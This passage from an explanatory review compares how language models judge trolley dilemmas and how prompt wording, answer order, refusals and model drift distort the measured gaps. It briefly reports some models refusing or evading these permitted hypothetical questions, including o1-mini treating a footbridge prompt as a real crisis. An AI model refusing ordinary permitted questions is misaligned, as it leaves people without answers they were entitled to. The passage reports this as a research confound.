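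| | Described | 100% (0%) | 0% (0%) | 100 |
| | Permissibility | 100% (0%) | 92% (0%) | 8 |
| o3-mini | Original | 100% (0%) | 2% (86%) | 98 |
| | Reversed | 100% (0%) | 2% (52%) | 98 |
| | Described | 100% (0%) | 71% (0%) | 29 |
| | Permissibility | 100% (0%) | 53% (0%) | 47 |
| o3 | Original | 86% (14%) | 5% (55%) | 81 |
| | Reversed | 94% (6%) | 6% (28%) | 88 |
| | Described | 94% (6%) | 43% (30%) | 51 |
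| | Permissibility | 97% (2%) | 9% (3%) | 88 |

All 16 gaps are positive, but they range from 8 to 100 points. With 100 requests, each percentage has a margin of error of up to about 10 points, which is far too little to explain that range.

The order of the models also changes with the wording. GPT-4o has the smallest gap of the four models with the original wording and ties for the largest when the prompt describes the scene. GPT-4o-mini has a near-total gap with three wordings and hardly any with the fourth. A study that used only one of these prompts could therefore have ranked the models in an order that would not hold with another.

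The described wording is probably the best single guide, because it doesn't rely on the model to recall the right dilemma and it leaves few answers unclear. With this wording, both models without reasoning always accept pulling the lever and never accept the push. The reasoning models accept the push fairly often, so their answers differ less between the two cases. Himmelreich's data therefore match the earlier finding by Pfeffer and colleagues that reasoning makes a model readier to push. They don't match the finding that reasoning also makes a model readier to pull the lever, because GPT-4o-mini, which has no reasoning mode, almost always accepted pulling it.

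### Refusals

Refusals can make the gap between the two cases look smaller or larger, depending on which case the model refuses to answer. GPT-4o gave no clear answer to 69% of the original switch prompts, which brought its acceptance rate for the switch closer to its rate of zero for the push. o3-mini refused on the footbridge case instead. With the original wording, it said no to pushing in only 12 of 100 requests and refused to answer 86, so its 98-point gap doesn't show an almost absolute objection to pushing. If every refusal were counted as a yes, the gap would be 12 points. When the prompt described the scene, o3-mini stopped refusing and mostly answered yes.

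Some refusals have little to do with moral judgment. In the data from Pfeffer and colleagues, Himmelreich found 28 replies in which o1-mini treated the footbridge prompt as a real crisis and directed the user to mental health services, which it never did with the switch prompt.

Leaving refusals out of the calculation makes the result depend on what counts as a refusal. Many GPT-4o replies opened with an apology and then discussed the dilemma at length. Himmelreich classed these as evasive, to match the earlier study, and counted 13.7% of the switch replies as refusals. A stricter rule would have counted 43.6%. GPT-4o answered yes to 30.3% of all requests, but excluding refusals raises that share to 35% under the first rule and 54% under the second.

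GPT-4o seems to give unclear answers when the prompt asks for advice about a dilemma that it only names. Either describing the scene or asking about permissibility was enough to remove the unclear answers. Himmelreich attributes them to the question "Should I?", which asks the model for advice and may set off its safety training. That can't be the whole explanation, because the wording that describes the scene also asks "Should I pull the lever?", and GPT-4o answered yes all 100 times.

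Himmelreich also concludes that the refusals had hidden a willingness to pull the lever. The described and permissibility wordings support this, but another variation counts against it. When he asked "Should *you* pull the lever?", unclear answers fell to 3%, and GPT-4o said yes on 38 requests and no on 59, so removing refusals doesn't always bring out the same opinion.

Whether a model refuses to answer can also depend on the story. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on twenty established moral dilemmas. With thinking mode off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every request about the two veterinary dilemmas and none about the other eighteen, while GPT-5.6-Luna answered all twenty. If safety training makes a model refuse one trolley case but not the other, the difference will look like a moral distinction.

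Researchers handle refusals in several ways. Pfeffer and colleagues and Himmelreich report them separately, so readers can decide how to count them. Others count a refusal as a decision not to act, which lowers acceptance most in whichever case draws more refusals. If that is the footbridge case, the gap between the two cases grows. *OMIT the Action* (2026) instead uses a prompt with the instruction "Do not refuse, abstain, or hedge." This fills in the missing answers, though possibly with verdicts the model would not have given if it could decline.

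### "Should I?" and "Is it permissible?"

GPT-4o-mini called pushing the man permissible on 92% of requests but almost never said that the user should push him. These answers are compatible, because an act can be permissible without being something anyone ought to do. The 8-point gap between the cases on permissibility and the 100-point gap on what the user should do therefore measure different things, and neither is the model's true gap.

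The permissibility wording more closely matches the website experiment by Hauser and colleagues, which found a gap of 78 points among the site's visitors. With that wording, GPT-4o and o3 have larger gaps than the visitors did, and o3-mini and GPT-4o-mini have smaller ones.

The answers from o3 are harder to reconcile. In 43% of the prompts that described the scene, o3 answered that the user should push, but it called pushing permissible in only 9% of the prompts that named the case without describing it. Anything a person should do is also permissible, so the second figure should be at least as high as the first. The difference in description could explain the gap, but Himmelreich didn't test the permissibility question with a full description. That combination would be the most useful one for comparing models with people.

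### The pull of "yes" and "no"

Another reason to distrust GPT-4o-mini's small gap is that the model may favor the answer "yes" regardless of what it means. With the original wording, it answered yes to pulling the lever on all 100 requests. Himmelreich also asked the models whether the user should *not* pull the lever, with "Yes, don't pull the lever" and "No, pull the lever" as the possible answers, and GPT-4o-mini chose yes 91% of the time. A preference for "yes" can't explain all its answers, since it answers no to "Should I push?", but this possibility makes 92% an unreliable estimate of how often the model judges the push acceptable.

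The order of the options also matters. Reversing "Yes or No" lowered GPT-4o-mini's acceptance of pulling the lever from 100% to 88%. In the footbridge case, it hardly changed how often the reasoning models said yes, but it turned many of their refusals to answer into "no" answers, which rose from 12% to 46% for o3-mini and from 40% to 66% for o3. Order had an even stronger effect on refusals in one task from *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), which tests choices between a gamble and a sure option. Claude Opus 5.5 refused that task on 89% of calls when the gamble came first and on 1% when the sure option came first.

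Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, had already found that the way earlier studies presented the options confounded their results. To separate the influences behind this effect, Huang asked models both whether they approved of an act and whether they opposed it, varied whether yes or no came first, and also replaced the words with neutral labels such as A and B. He reports each influence on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 is the strongest possible bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking had a bias of 0.70 towards the word "no" and 0.21 towards whichever option came last. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had almost no bias towards either word, but a bias of 0.42 towards giving an affirmative verdict, even when the answer was only a letter.

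One might hope that such a bias would do no harm here, since a bias that raised both acceptance rates equally would cancel out of the gap. It doesn't raise them equally. Huang found that the form of the question matters most when a model is close to undecided and hardly at all when its mind is made up. He describes this with a curve:

acceptance = σ((θ ± m) / s), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is how strongly the model favours the sacrifice, from −1 to 1, and m is how much the question's form affects the answer. The sign is plus when the form favours accepting the sacrifice and minus when the form favours rejecting it. The parameter s is small for a model that switches abruptly from no to yes and large for one that hedges.

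A hypothetical model with m = 0.3 and s = 0.2 firmly favours pulling the lever (θ = 0.8) and is neutral about the push (θ = 0).

| Invented model | Form favours accepting | Form favours rejecting |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 99.6% | 92.4% |
| Footbridge | 81.8% | 18.2% |
| Gap | 17.8 | 74.2 |

The model's attitudes to the two cases are the same in both columns, but one questionnaire would show a small gap and the other a gap almost as large as the one found on the Harvard website. Averaging the two forms gives a gap of about 46 points. Huang also had models state a decision in their own words, which a second model then classified. Two families of classifying models agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored. This looks like a good way to ask about trolley cases too, though his twenty dilemmas do not test the contrast between switch and footbridge.

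### The same model on another day

Himmelreich used the same dated version of GPT-4o and the same switch prompt as Pfeffer and colleagues. The model answered yes on 41.5% of requests in Pfeffer and colleagues' study, on 30.3% when Himmelreich ran the prompt on 5 March 2026, and on 14% when he ran it again nine days later. Acceptance of the footbridge push stayed at or near zero throughout, so the gap between the two cases shrank from 41.5 points to 30.2 and then 14.

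Chance is a poor explanation for the second drop. If the true rate had stayed at 30%, a sample of 100 would contain 14 or fewer yes answers less than one time in a thousand. The rate had also been steady on 5 March, staying between 30.0% and 30.4% in each quarter of the session. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI changed a safety filter that operates outside the model, but he couldn't check because he hadn't recorded the code that identifies OpenAI's server configuration.

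Not all models are this unstable. Huang sent the same prompts to three models again after three days to four weeks. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer 97.5% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 98.8%, and GPT-5.6-Luna 85.6%. GPT-5.6-Luna's changes went in both directions, so its average stance barely moved. GPT-4o's average did move, so a researcher who tested it on the switch case one week and the footbridge case the next could have mistaken a change in OpenAI's servers for part of the gap between the two cases.

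### Newer models

In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five newer models 100 moral scenarios in April 2026, with their reasoning either turned on or turned off or set to a minimum. Each model answered every scenario three times in each mode, and the majority answer counted as its verdict. The models also had to name an ethical framework and state the principle they were applying.

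All five models permitted pulling the lever. Without extended reasoning, only Gemini 3 Flash permitted the push.

| Model | Switch | Footbridge | Principle given for the footbridge verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Permissible | Not permissible | Do not deliberately kill an innocent person as a means of saving others |
| GPT-5.5 | Permissible | Not permissible | Do not intentionally kill an innocent person to achieve a good outcome |
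| Gemini 3 Flash | Permissible | Permissible | Choose whatever brings the greatest net benefit |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Permissible | Not permissible | Do not use a person merely as a means, whatever the consequences |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Permissible | Not permissible | Rights forbid using people merely as means to a greater good |

Majority verdicts are a coarse measure because they would show no gap for a model that accepted pulling the lever every time and pushing the man two times out of three. Gemini's verdicts had the highest confidence rating, 5 out of 5, in both cases, though. The experiment also mixes the two questions that gave very different results for GPT-4o-mini, since the scenarios ask what "you" should do while the verdict is about what is permissible.

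Turning reasoning on made little difference to the verdicts in these two cases, as far as the published results show. The models stayed unanimous about the lever. Gemini changed its verdict on only one of the 100 scenarios, a different trolley case, so it must still have permitted the push. Claude also changed only one verdict. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek and Qwen changed between six and nine each, but Madur lists the individual footbridge votes only for the mode without extended reasoning. The reasoning modes also aren't equivalent across companies. Claude used an average of 33 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning per answer, and Qwen used 2,639.

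In the principles they gave for the footbridge, four of the five models appealed to killing as a means or to intentional killing, and none of the five mentioned bodily force. The same models gave quite different rules for the lever. GPT-5.5 stated that when every option involves harm, one should choose the option that minimizes loss of life. On the footbridge, that rule recommends the push, as does DeepSeek's rule about maximizing utility, so neither model can have reached both verdicts by consistently applying the principle it gave for the lever.

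The models were very probably also trained on the standard philosophical commentary. Madur warns that they may agree on familiar cases because they memorized it. For example, GPT-5.5 wrote in its answer about the lever that the worker is not a means in the same direct way as in "some other trolley variants", although the prompt had mentioned no others.

When Madur reworded the stories, every model gave matching verdicts on at least nine of the ten pairs of paraphrases. This doesn't necessarily contradict Himmelreich's results, because Madur changed the story's wording and kept the same answer format and instructions, whereas Himmelreich changed the question.

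The same gap appears in a group of smaller models. *CORDA* (Singh, Williams and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from companies including Google, Mistral, Meta and Alibaba, shuffling the option labels on every run. All ten pulled the lever in more than 90% of runs, but nine declined to push in more than half, a gap of more than 40 points for each of the nine. Most of them still declined when the prompt told them to follow a ranked list of rules with minimizing human harm at the top. This suggests that they weren't declining just because the user's wishes were unclear.

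Singh and colleagues count refusals as inaction, so some of this gap could come from refusals. Refusals are unlikely to matter much for nine of the models, which refused fewer than 2.6% of prompts across the whole benchmark. The exception is OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which refused 19%.

Other recent studies use the same scenes but don't yield a comparable figure. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues, 2026) offered pushing, switching and doing nothing as three options in a single question, so a model's choice of the switch doesn't show whether it would push if that were the only way to save anyone. In a footbridge prompt from *ABHBench* (2026), the model plays an android that can push another android off the bridge to save one human, which changes the victim, the agent and the numbers.

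### What the gap can establish

Both cases trade one life for five. A model whose verdict depended only on the number of deaths would answer them alike, so a gap between clear answers means that something else in the prompt affects the verdict. The best examples have no refusals. When Himmelreich described the scene, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each answered yes to pulling the lever and no to the push in all 100 runs of each case.

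The gap doesn't show which difference between the cases matters to the models, because the cases differ in both causal role and personal force. GPT-4o's 100-point gap would fit a model that also rejects every remote push, because it objects to harm as a means with or without personal force. It would equally fit a model that accepts every remote push and objects to harm as a means only when someone uses personal force. Sending another thousand requests about the same two cases would not help to choose between these explanations.

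Other differences between the prompts, rather than either distinction, may explain the models' answers. Pulling the lever moves a trolley, while pushing moves a person. In Himmelreich's description, the footbridge victim is "a large person" standing beside the speaker, while the victim on the side track is tied down some distance away. The word "push" followed by "person" may also be enough to trigger a safety filter that the mention of a lever would not.

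When a model gives the same answer to the switch and footbridge cases, the result is also hard to interpret. Gemini 3 Flash's answers may not be affected by personal force or by whether the death is a means or a side effect. Or each feature may have a small effect that never outweighs saving the five. To find out, a researcher has to change one feature and hold the other fixed.

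## Do models object to harm as a means when no one is pushed?

Two recent models may object to harm as a means even when no one is pushed, but the evidence is limited. When Madur tested five models in April 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 accepted the switch case but rejected the loop case, in which the agent also just flips a switch but needs the trolley to hit someone. Three small models from 2024 showed no consistent objection to the loop case, and one accepted it far more often than the switch case.

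Both results come from comparing the switch with the loop. These cases differ in track layout as well as causal role, and the results from the Harvard website suggest that such details can lower acceptance as much as causal role does. Comparing the two versions of the loop avoids this problem.

### Switch and loop in three small models

In *Revisiting the Trolley Problem for AI*, Hatemo, Weickhardt and colleagues (2025) gave the switch, loop and footbridge cases to three open models. Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B, Mistral's Ministral-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B each have seven or eight billion parameters. Each prompt assigned the model an age, a nationality and a gender, and told it to answer "with all the typical stereotypes of this persona". There were 852 personas, 142 for each of six nationalities. The models answered in their own words, and another language model classified each answer as intervening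 or not.

The human figures come from the Moral Machine website, where about 68,000 people answered each case. For the six nationalities, the paper gives the share of people who intervened and each model's difference from that share. Adding the two gives the model's rate. For example, 86.3% of Americans accepted the switch case, and Qwen's rate with American personas was 6.3 points lower, at 80.0%.

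Each cell below gives the acceptance rates for switch, loop and footbridge, in that order. The last row is a simple average of the six nationalities.

| Nationality | People | Ministral | LLaMA | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 86.3 / 79.4 / 55.2 | 94.7 / 96.1 / 60.8 | 92.7 / 98.6 / 58.9 | 80.0 / 91.2 / 27.0 |
| Brazilian | 84.3 / 73.1 / 53.8 | 90.7 / 91.4 / 91.2 | 96.5 / 76.1 / 50.0 | 21.3 / 83.6 / 28.3 |
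| French | 90.5 / 81.3 / 46.3 | 63.5 / 75.4 / 28.7 | 100.0 / 81.5 / 81.4 | 20.0 / 63.3 / 17.1 |
| German | 85.0 / 78.2 / 46.0 | 82.7 / 90.6 / 68.1 | 68.0 / 83.4 / 48.3 | 62.0 / 80.4 / 66.9 |
| Russian | 81.0 / 76.3 / 42.6 | 98.0 / 95.3 / 73.7 | 91.7 / 92.8 / 57.4 | 69.4 / 84.4 / 46.8 |
| Spanish | 86.2 / 80.0 / 46.3 | 80.0 / 87.3 / 78.3 | 84.8 / 73.3 / 34.6 | 31.3 / 62.5 / 26.9 |
| Average | 85.6 / 78.1 / 48.4 | 84.9 / 89.4 / 66.8 | 89.0 / 84.3 / 55.1 | 47.3 / 77.6 / 35.5 |

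People of all six nationalities accepted the loop less often than the switch, by between 4.7 and 11.2 points. The models accepted the loop less often in only four of the 18 combinations of model and nationality, and more often in the other 14.

Qwen's acceptance rose from switch to loop for every nationality, by 11 points for American personas and 62 for Brazilian ones. It could have fallen a long way, so this is clear evidence against a human-like drop in these prompts. Ministral's rates changed by less than 12 points in either direction, about as much as chance could produce with 142 personas. LLaMA's acceptance fell by 4.7 points on average, not far from the human drop of 7.5, but it fell sharply for Brazilian, French and Spanish personas and rose for the other three.

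Acceptance was lowest in the footbridge case for most of the 18 combinations. It was below the loop rate in all of them, though the difference was 0.2 points or less for Ministral's Brazilian personas and LLaMA's French ones. So the models did react to something about the footbridge case, but they usually didn't react the same way to the loop case, which also uses the victim as a means. The gap between the switch and footbridge cases can also be misleading. Qwen's rates for the two differ by only 12 points on average because it so often declined to pull the lever in the switch case.

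### How much can the personas show?

Changing the persona affected the answers more than changing the case from switch to loop affects people's. Averaged over the three cases, LLaMA intervened in 68.1% of its answers with the persona of a Brazilian woman and 84.7% with that of a Brazilian man. The gap of nearly 17 points is more than twice the average drop among people from switch to loop.

Changing the persona's nationality also changed the prompt's language. Native speakers translated the prompts into six languages, so the gap between Qwen's 80% for Americans and 21% for Brazilians on the same dilemma may reflect the translation as much as the stereotype. The French prompt that the paper prints as an example of the switch case describes the footbridge. This is probably an error in the paper rather than in the experiment, because Ministral would probably not have accepted one case 63.5%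 of the time and the other 28.7% if the French personas had received the footbridge text for both.

The wording of the loop case may also have been unclear. Hatemo and colleagues describe the loop as a track that circles back to the five unless a lone person blocks the trolley, but they don't print the prompt. If the prompt didn't make clear that the victim's body had to stop the trolley, a small model might have treated the case as an ordinary switch with extra track. That would explain similar answers to the two cases, but not a rise of 62 points. Something else in the wording, the translation or the classification of answers must have had a large effect, and that effect could easily have hidden a fall of the size found in people.

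Hatemo and colleagues warn that the classifier may have misread ambiguous answers, although they supplemented it with human checks. The human reference is also imperfect. Most of these visitors answered all three cases, and if their earlier answers influenced their later ones, the measured fall among humans would be too small.

These results show no sign of a stable means effect in the three models, though they can't rule out a small one. Models of this size are also a poor guide to the behavior of much larger models.

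### The loop in newer models

Madur's five models are much larger and answered without personas. These are their majority verdicts without extended reasoning:

| Model | Switch | Loop | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Permissible | Not permissible | Not permissible |
| GPT-5.5 | Permissible | Not permissible | Not permissible |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Permissible | Permissible | Not permissible |
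| Qwen3.5-397B | Permissible | Permissible | Not permissible |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |

Claude, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3.5 all accepted the switch and rejected the footbridge, but they differed on the loop, where the death is a means but no one is pushed. Claude and GPT-5.5 rejected it. DeepSeek and Qwen3.5 accepted it, so using the victim was not enough on its own to make them reject the act. Gemini accepted every case.

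A means effect is the natural explanation for Claude's and GPT-5.5's answers, but not the only one. They were also the only two of the five models to reject "Child vs. Adults", a scenario whose title suggests a choice about whose lives count for more, not about using anyone as a means. Perhaps both models are more likely to reject trolley cases that depart from the standard version.

The models' confidence ratings suggest that the loop verdict tells us more about GPT-5.5 than about Claude. Claude rated its confidence in pulling the ordinary lever at 3 out of 5, so a minor change to the story might have been enough to reverse its answer. GPT-5.5 rated its confidence at 5, yet something in the loop case still reversed its answer. The ratings don't precisely measure how close either model was to changing its mind.

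DeepSeek and Qwen3.5 rejected the footbridge push on the grounds that it uses a person merely as a means, yet both accepted the loop, where the agent seems to do the same. These judgments would be consistent if, as Kamm argues, the agent in the loop doesn't intend the hit. The models could also have missed the victim's role in the loop, but Madur doesn't print the wording that would help show whether they did.

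Three answers per case are very few. Madur also ran Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen3.5 at temperature 0, which makes a model choose its most likely next word each time, so repeating a question to these models mostly repeats the answer. The table therefore shows which judgment each model favored, but not how strongly.

### Ned and Oscar

*Human Realignment* (Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim, 2025) includes a closer comparison. The study tested three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o3-mini) on 41 stories. Twenty-five are very short cases from the online game *Absurd Trolley Problems*. Most of the longer ones, including two versions of the loop, come from John Mikhail's experiments with people.

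Ned's story is the ordinary loop case, in which the victim's death is a means. Oscar's story adds a heavy object behind the victim, which makes the death a side effect. This is the only pair in the set that isolates the causal role of the death without involving personal force.

Mikhail found that acceptance fell from 62% among the 150 people who judged Oscar to 48% among the 159 who judged Ned, a difference unlikely to be chance (p is about 0.01). In the same set, 73% of people accepted the plain switch case. Acceptance therefore fell 25 points from the switch case to Ned's loop, and 11 of those points were already lost in Oscar's case, where the death is not a means.

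The paper shows the models' rates for individual stories only as points on a graph, without figures for Ned and Oscar. Across all 41 stories, where human acceptance was 10 points higher, the models' acceptance was on average only 3.3 points higher. If Ned and Oscar followed this average, the 14-point difference in human acceptance would correspond to a difference of less than 5 points for the models. This estimate is extrapolated from stories that mostly vary something else, so it only suggests that the models' difference is small.

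The experiment could also have missed an effect in o3-mini as large as the human one, because it gave that model each story only 25 times, compared with 300 times for GPT-3.5 and 175 for GPT-4. With 25 answers per story, a difference near the middle of the scale would have to approach 30 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

If a model judged Ned and Oscar differently, it could be responding either to the causal role of the harm or to the agent's intention, since Ned seems to intend the collision. In another of Mikhail's stories, Mark diverts the train exactly as in the plain switch case, but he doesn't care about the five and wants to kill the man on the side track, whom he hates. The death is still a side effect of the rescue, yet only 4 of 20 people accepted the act. A model that judged Mark harshly but treated Ned and Oscar alike would be responding to the agent's motive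 rather than the causal role of the harm.

### Models that accept almost every sacrifice

Engel and colleagues found that, averaged over the stories, the models chose to intervene 64% of the time and people 52%. GPT-4 reached 79% and o3-mini 76%. GPT-3.5 was close to the human average, but it declined to decide in 24% of its answers, and the researchers counted those as not intervening.

The size of this difference is doubtful because the scoring has at least two problems. In one story, a man can save five people by throwing a switch that harms nobody. The human benchmark for throwing it is 30%, which can hardly be the share of people who approve. In the transplant story, as printed in the appendix, pulling the lever makes the surgeon do *nothing*. GPT-4 pulled it almost every time. The paper reports this as sacrificing the healthy patient, but GPT-4 may have been protecting her.

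In the basic switch case, GPT-4 pulled the lever every time, compared with 73% of visitors to the online game. Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Pull or Not to Pull?*, gave 14 models the same case from that game, and all of them pulled the lever too.

Such high acceptance creates a ceiling effect. A model that is nearly certain to accept a sacrifice may object somewhat more when the death is a means, but its acceptance rate would barely fall.

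The table shows how much a ceiling could hide if a model had the same means effect as Feltz and May's studies without contact, an odds ratio of about 2.2. Dividing the model's odds of acceptance in the side-effect case, p / (1 − p), by 2.2 gives its odds in the means case. The last column gives the number of requests per case a researcher would need for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

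| Acceptance, side effect | Acceptance, means | Fall in points | Requests needed per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72% | 53.9% | 18.1 | about 110 |
| 90% | 80.4% | 9.6 | about 210 |
| 95% | 89.6% | 5.4 | about 380 |
| 99% | 97.8% | 1.2 | about 1,800 |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.1 | about 17,500 |

The strength of the objection is the same in every row. With 100 requests per case, a common number, an objection of this strength would probably go undetected in any model that accepts 90% or more of side-effect cases. All the models that Himmelreich tested with a full description of the switch case accepted it 94% to 100% of the time. Even if such a model accepted both loop cases every time, it could still have a human-sized means effect, though not a very large one.

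One remedy is to reduce the benefit of the sacrifice, but a small reduction isn't enough. When pulling the lever killed four people to save five, human acceptance in the online game fell to 68%, while all the models that Ding and colleagues tested still pulled it. A researcher could keep reducing the benefit until a model became undecided, then check whether this took a smaller reduction for Ned than for Oscar.

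A finer scale, such as the seven-point one that Cushman and colleagues used, would also help because it can record weaker approval that a yes-or-no question would miss. The probabilities that a model assigns to "yes" and "no" serve the same purpose if the developer makes them available, and they remain informative at temperature 0.

Engel and colleagues tried one scale of this kind, though not for the models' own judgments. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 how many people would intervene in each story, with seven possible answers from "almost none" to "almost all". Based on the actual human rates, the correct answer was "about half" for Ned and "many", one step higher, for Oscar. But across the stories, the models' estimates rose by only 0.15 steps for each one-step rise in human acceptance. A difference as specific as the one between Ned and Oscar would be hard to detect with such a weak relationship.

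### Telling a model not to trade lives

Engel and colleagues also told the models to decide according to human dignity, which they described as compromised when a person becomes "a mere means to an end". But they ruled out any balancing of lives and told the models to disregard both the purpose of the act and the number of people it could save. A model that obeyed fully would have no reason to treat Oscar differently from Ned, so the instruction may not bring out a means effect.

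The reasoning model, o3-mini, seems to have followed the instruction. Its acceptance dropped to zero in the basic switch case, where the agent uses nobody. Across all the stories it intervened only 13% of the time, and in most of them its rate was near zero. Rates this low can hide a difference between the two loops just as well as the earlier rates near the maximum did. With the instruction, GPT-3.5 abstained in 69% of its answers.

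GPT-4's responses were more useful because it still pulled the lever every time in the basic switch case but never chose the footbridge push, which left room for the loop versions to fall anywhere in between. Its choices were also closer to people's with this instruction than with any other. Its answers about Ned and Oscar under this instruction are therefore probably the most informative in the dataset, but the paper again reports them only as points on a graph.

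In one experiment, *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024) used only stories whose harms and benefits people had rated as mild, because severe harm can overshadow everything else. Like the human participants, Anthropic's Claude-2 rated acts as less permissible when the harm was a means and avoidable.

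## Do models judge a push worse than the same death caused from a distance?

Nobody seems to have tested this directly. A direct test would compare a push with a trapdoor in otherwise identical stories. Greene and colleagues wrote a set of such cases in 2009, but no published study appears to have given them to language models. Researchers have instead used broader collections of "personal" and "impersonal" dilemmas. Models tend to reject personal harm more often, but the two kinds of dilemma differ in so many ways that this may have nothing to do with force.

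### Hands, pole and trapdoor

The victim is a means in all four of Greene and colleagues' footbridge versions, so causal role can't explain a difference between them. The pole version could look like this as a prompt:

> A runaway trolley is heading for five people who can't get off the track. Sam is on a footbridge over the track, next to a person with a heavy backpack. Sam can make this person fall onto the track by pushing them with a pole. The trolley will kill them, but their body will stop it before it reaches the five. Nothing else will save the five. Is it morally permissible for Sam to do this?

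The matching remote version replaces "pushing them with a pole" with "pushing a button that opens a trapdoor under them" and keeps the rest the same, so both prompts contain the word "pushing". An existing prompt would need more rewriting. The footbridge description that Himmelreich used has "push" or "pushed" three times, and swapping in a trapdoor would remove all three.

Two more versions complete the set. In one, Sam pushes the person with both hands. In the other, Sam and the button are far from the bridge. These invented acceptance rates show what a model would do if it reacted to only one feature:

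| What the model reacts to | Hands | Pole | Button beside the victim | Distant button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal force | 20% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Touch | 20% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Distance | 20% | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| None of these | 35% | 35% | 35% | 35% |

A real model could combine these patterns, with a smaller drop at each step. If it matched the last row but still accepted the switch case far more often, the gap would have to come from something else, such as causal role or Sam moving a person instead of a trolley.

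Violent wording needs a separate check because a push usually sounds more brutal than a trapdoor. A researcher could write each version twice, once in mild words and once in violent ones. Sam might "move" the person off the bridge with the pole, or press a button that "sends them plunging to their death". If acceptance depended on the wording rather than the method, the model would be reacting to the words. If the model accepted the pole less often than the button in both wordings, force would be the better explanation. The researcher could also include a harmless push, in which Sam uses the pole to shove someone out of the trolley's way. If the model did not clearly approve of this push, it would be reacting to the wording, since nobody gets hurt.

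A force effect would be hard to detect in a model whose acceptance is near zero, as it was for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini when Himmelreich described the push. If a model showed the human force effect of 0.40 standard deviations, its odds of acceptance would be about 2.1 times as high for the button as for the pole (a log odds ratio of 0.73, using the standard conversion of multiplying by π/√3). A model that accepted the button 50% of the time would then accept the pole about 33% of the time, and about 125 requests per version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A model that accepted the button 10% of the time would accept the pole about 5% of the time, and the same test would take about 450 requests per version. Raising the number of people saved could bring such a model's acceptance closer to 50%.

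### Studies that come close

*MoCa* (2023) pointed out that early trolley tests of language models varied few factors, mainly the number of people on each track and attributes such as their age or social status. Later studies added the loop case, which can be roughly compared with the footbridge case because the victim is a means of saving the others in both.

Models accept the footbridge less often than the loop. In Madur's test, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5 permitted the loop but not the footbridge. In the persona experiment by Hatemo and colleagues, acceptance was lower for the footbridge than for the loop by an average of 23 points for Ministral, 29 for LLaMA and 42 for Qwen, compared with 30 for people. A force effect would produce these results, but so would an objection to touching the victim or to moving a person into the trolley's path. A remote push could separate these explanations,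 but these tests did not include one.

*Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark designed to vary personal force independently. Its 23 dilemmas each have three on-off settings: personal force, harm as a means, and benefit to the agent. The combinations give eight variants of each dilemma, or 184 in total. Six models, including GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and LLaMA-3.2-90B, answered yes or no to the dilemmas as text descriptions, as captions the models had written themselves, and as pictures. A regression estimated the effect of each setting.

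The paper gives results for harm as a means and for benefit to the agent, but none for personal force. Yang and colleagues state that they analysed and plotted only statistically significant effects, so they may have found no significant effect of personal force, but the paper doesn't confirm this.

Even a published average would be weak evidence of whether models judge a push worse than a trapdoor, because the force setting often has little to do with force. The examples classed as personal force include phoning the parents of a friend who is self-harming and swearing an oath at a National Day ceremony. Another example, pulling two passengers out of a lifeboat, does fit the definition. One variant of the "footbridge" dilemma replaces the bridge with a car that has faulty brakes, which the agent can steer from six people towards three.

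### Personal and impersonal dilemmas

Much of the indirect evidence relies on a distinction from the early 2000s, when Greene's group wrote a set of stories for brain-imaging studies and divided the moral ones into personal and impersonal dilemmas. Personal dilemmas involve the agent closely in the harm and provoke more emotion. The footbridge case is the standard personal dilemma, and the switch case is the standard impersonal one.

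Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, put 60 of these scenarios to 30 people and two early GPT-3.5 models, davinci-002 and davinci-003. Some scenarios had no moral content and served as a comparison. Respondents said yes or no to each proposed act and explained why. Each model answered every scenario 30 times, at a temperature of 0.7 so that its answers would vary, according to an earlier version of the paper, *The Moral Turing Test* (2024).

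People and both models endorsed the sacrifice more often in impersonal dilemmas than in personal ones. The difference was 0.69 standard deviations for people, 2.23 for davinci-002 and 12.11 for davinci-003. Garcia and colleagues conclude that davinci-003 was more sensitive to the framing than people were. They also found that neither model was more utilitarian than people, and that davinci-003 was less utilitarian than people in personal dilemmas.

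The figure of 12.11 is davinci-003's gap divided by its standard deviation. For people, the standard deviation reflects disagreement between individuals, but for a model it reflects variation between repeated runs, which can be tiny. The figure therefore doesn't mean that davinci-003's gap was 18 times as large as the human one. Because no gap can exceed 100 percentage points, davinci-003's standard deviation must have been below 8.3 points. For example, a standard deviation of 3 points would make its gap about 36 points, while a human standard deviation of 20 points would make the human gap about 14. The paper shows the actual endorsement rates only in a graph.

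The main problem is that the personal and impersonal dilemmas differ in more than force, and more runs can't solve it. A personal dilemma usually also uses the victim as a means, as in the footbridge case, and it tends to describe more violence. One of Greene's personal dilemmas is about smothering a crying baby so that enemy soldiers won't find a group in hiding.

A simple calculation shows how misleading the comparison can be. Suppose a model accepts 80% of sacrifices when the harm is a side effect and 30% when it is a means, and personal force makes no difference to it. Suppose also that the harm is a means in nine of ten personal dilemmas and two of ten impersonal ones. The model's average acceptance will be:

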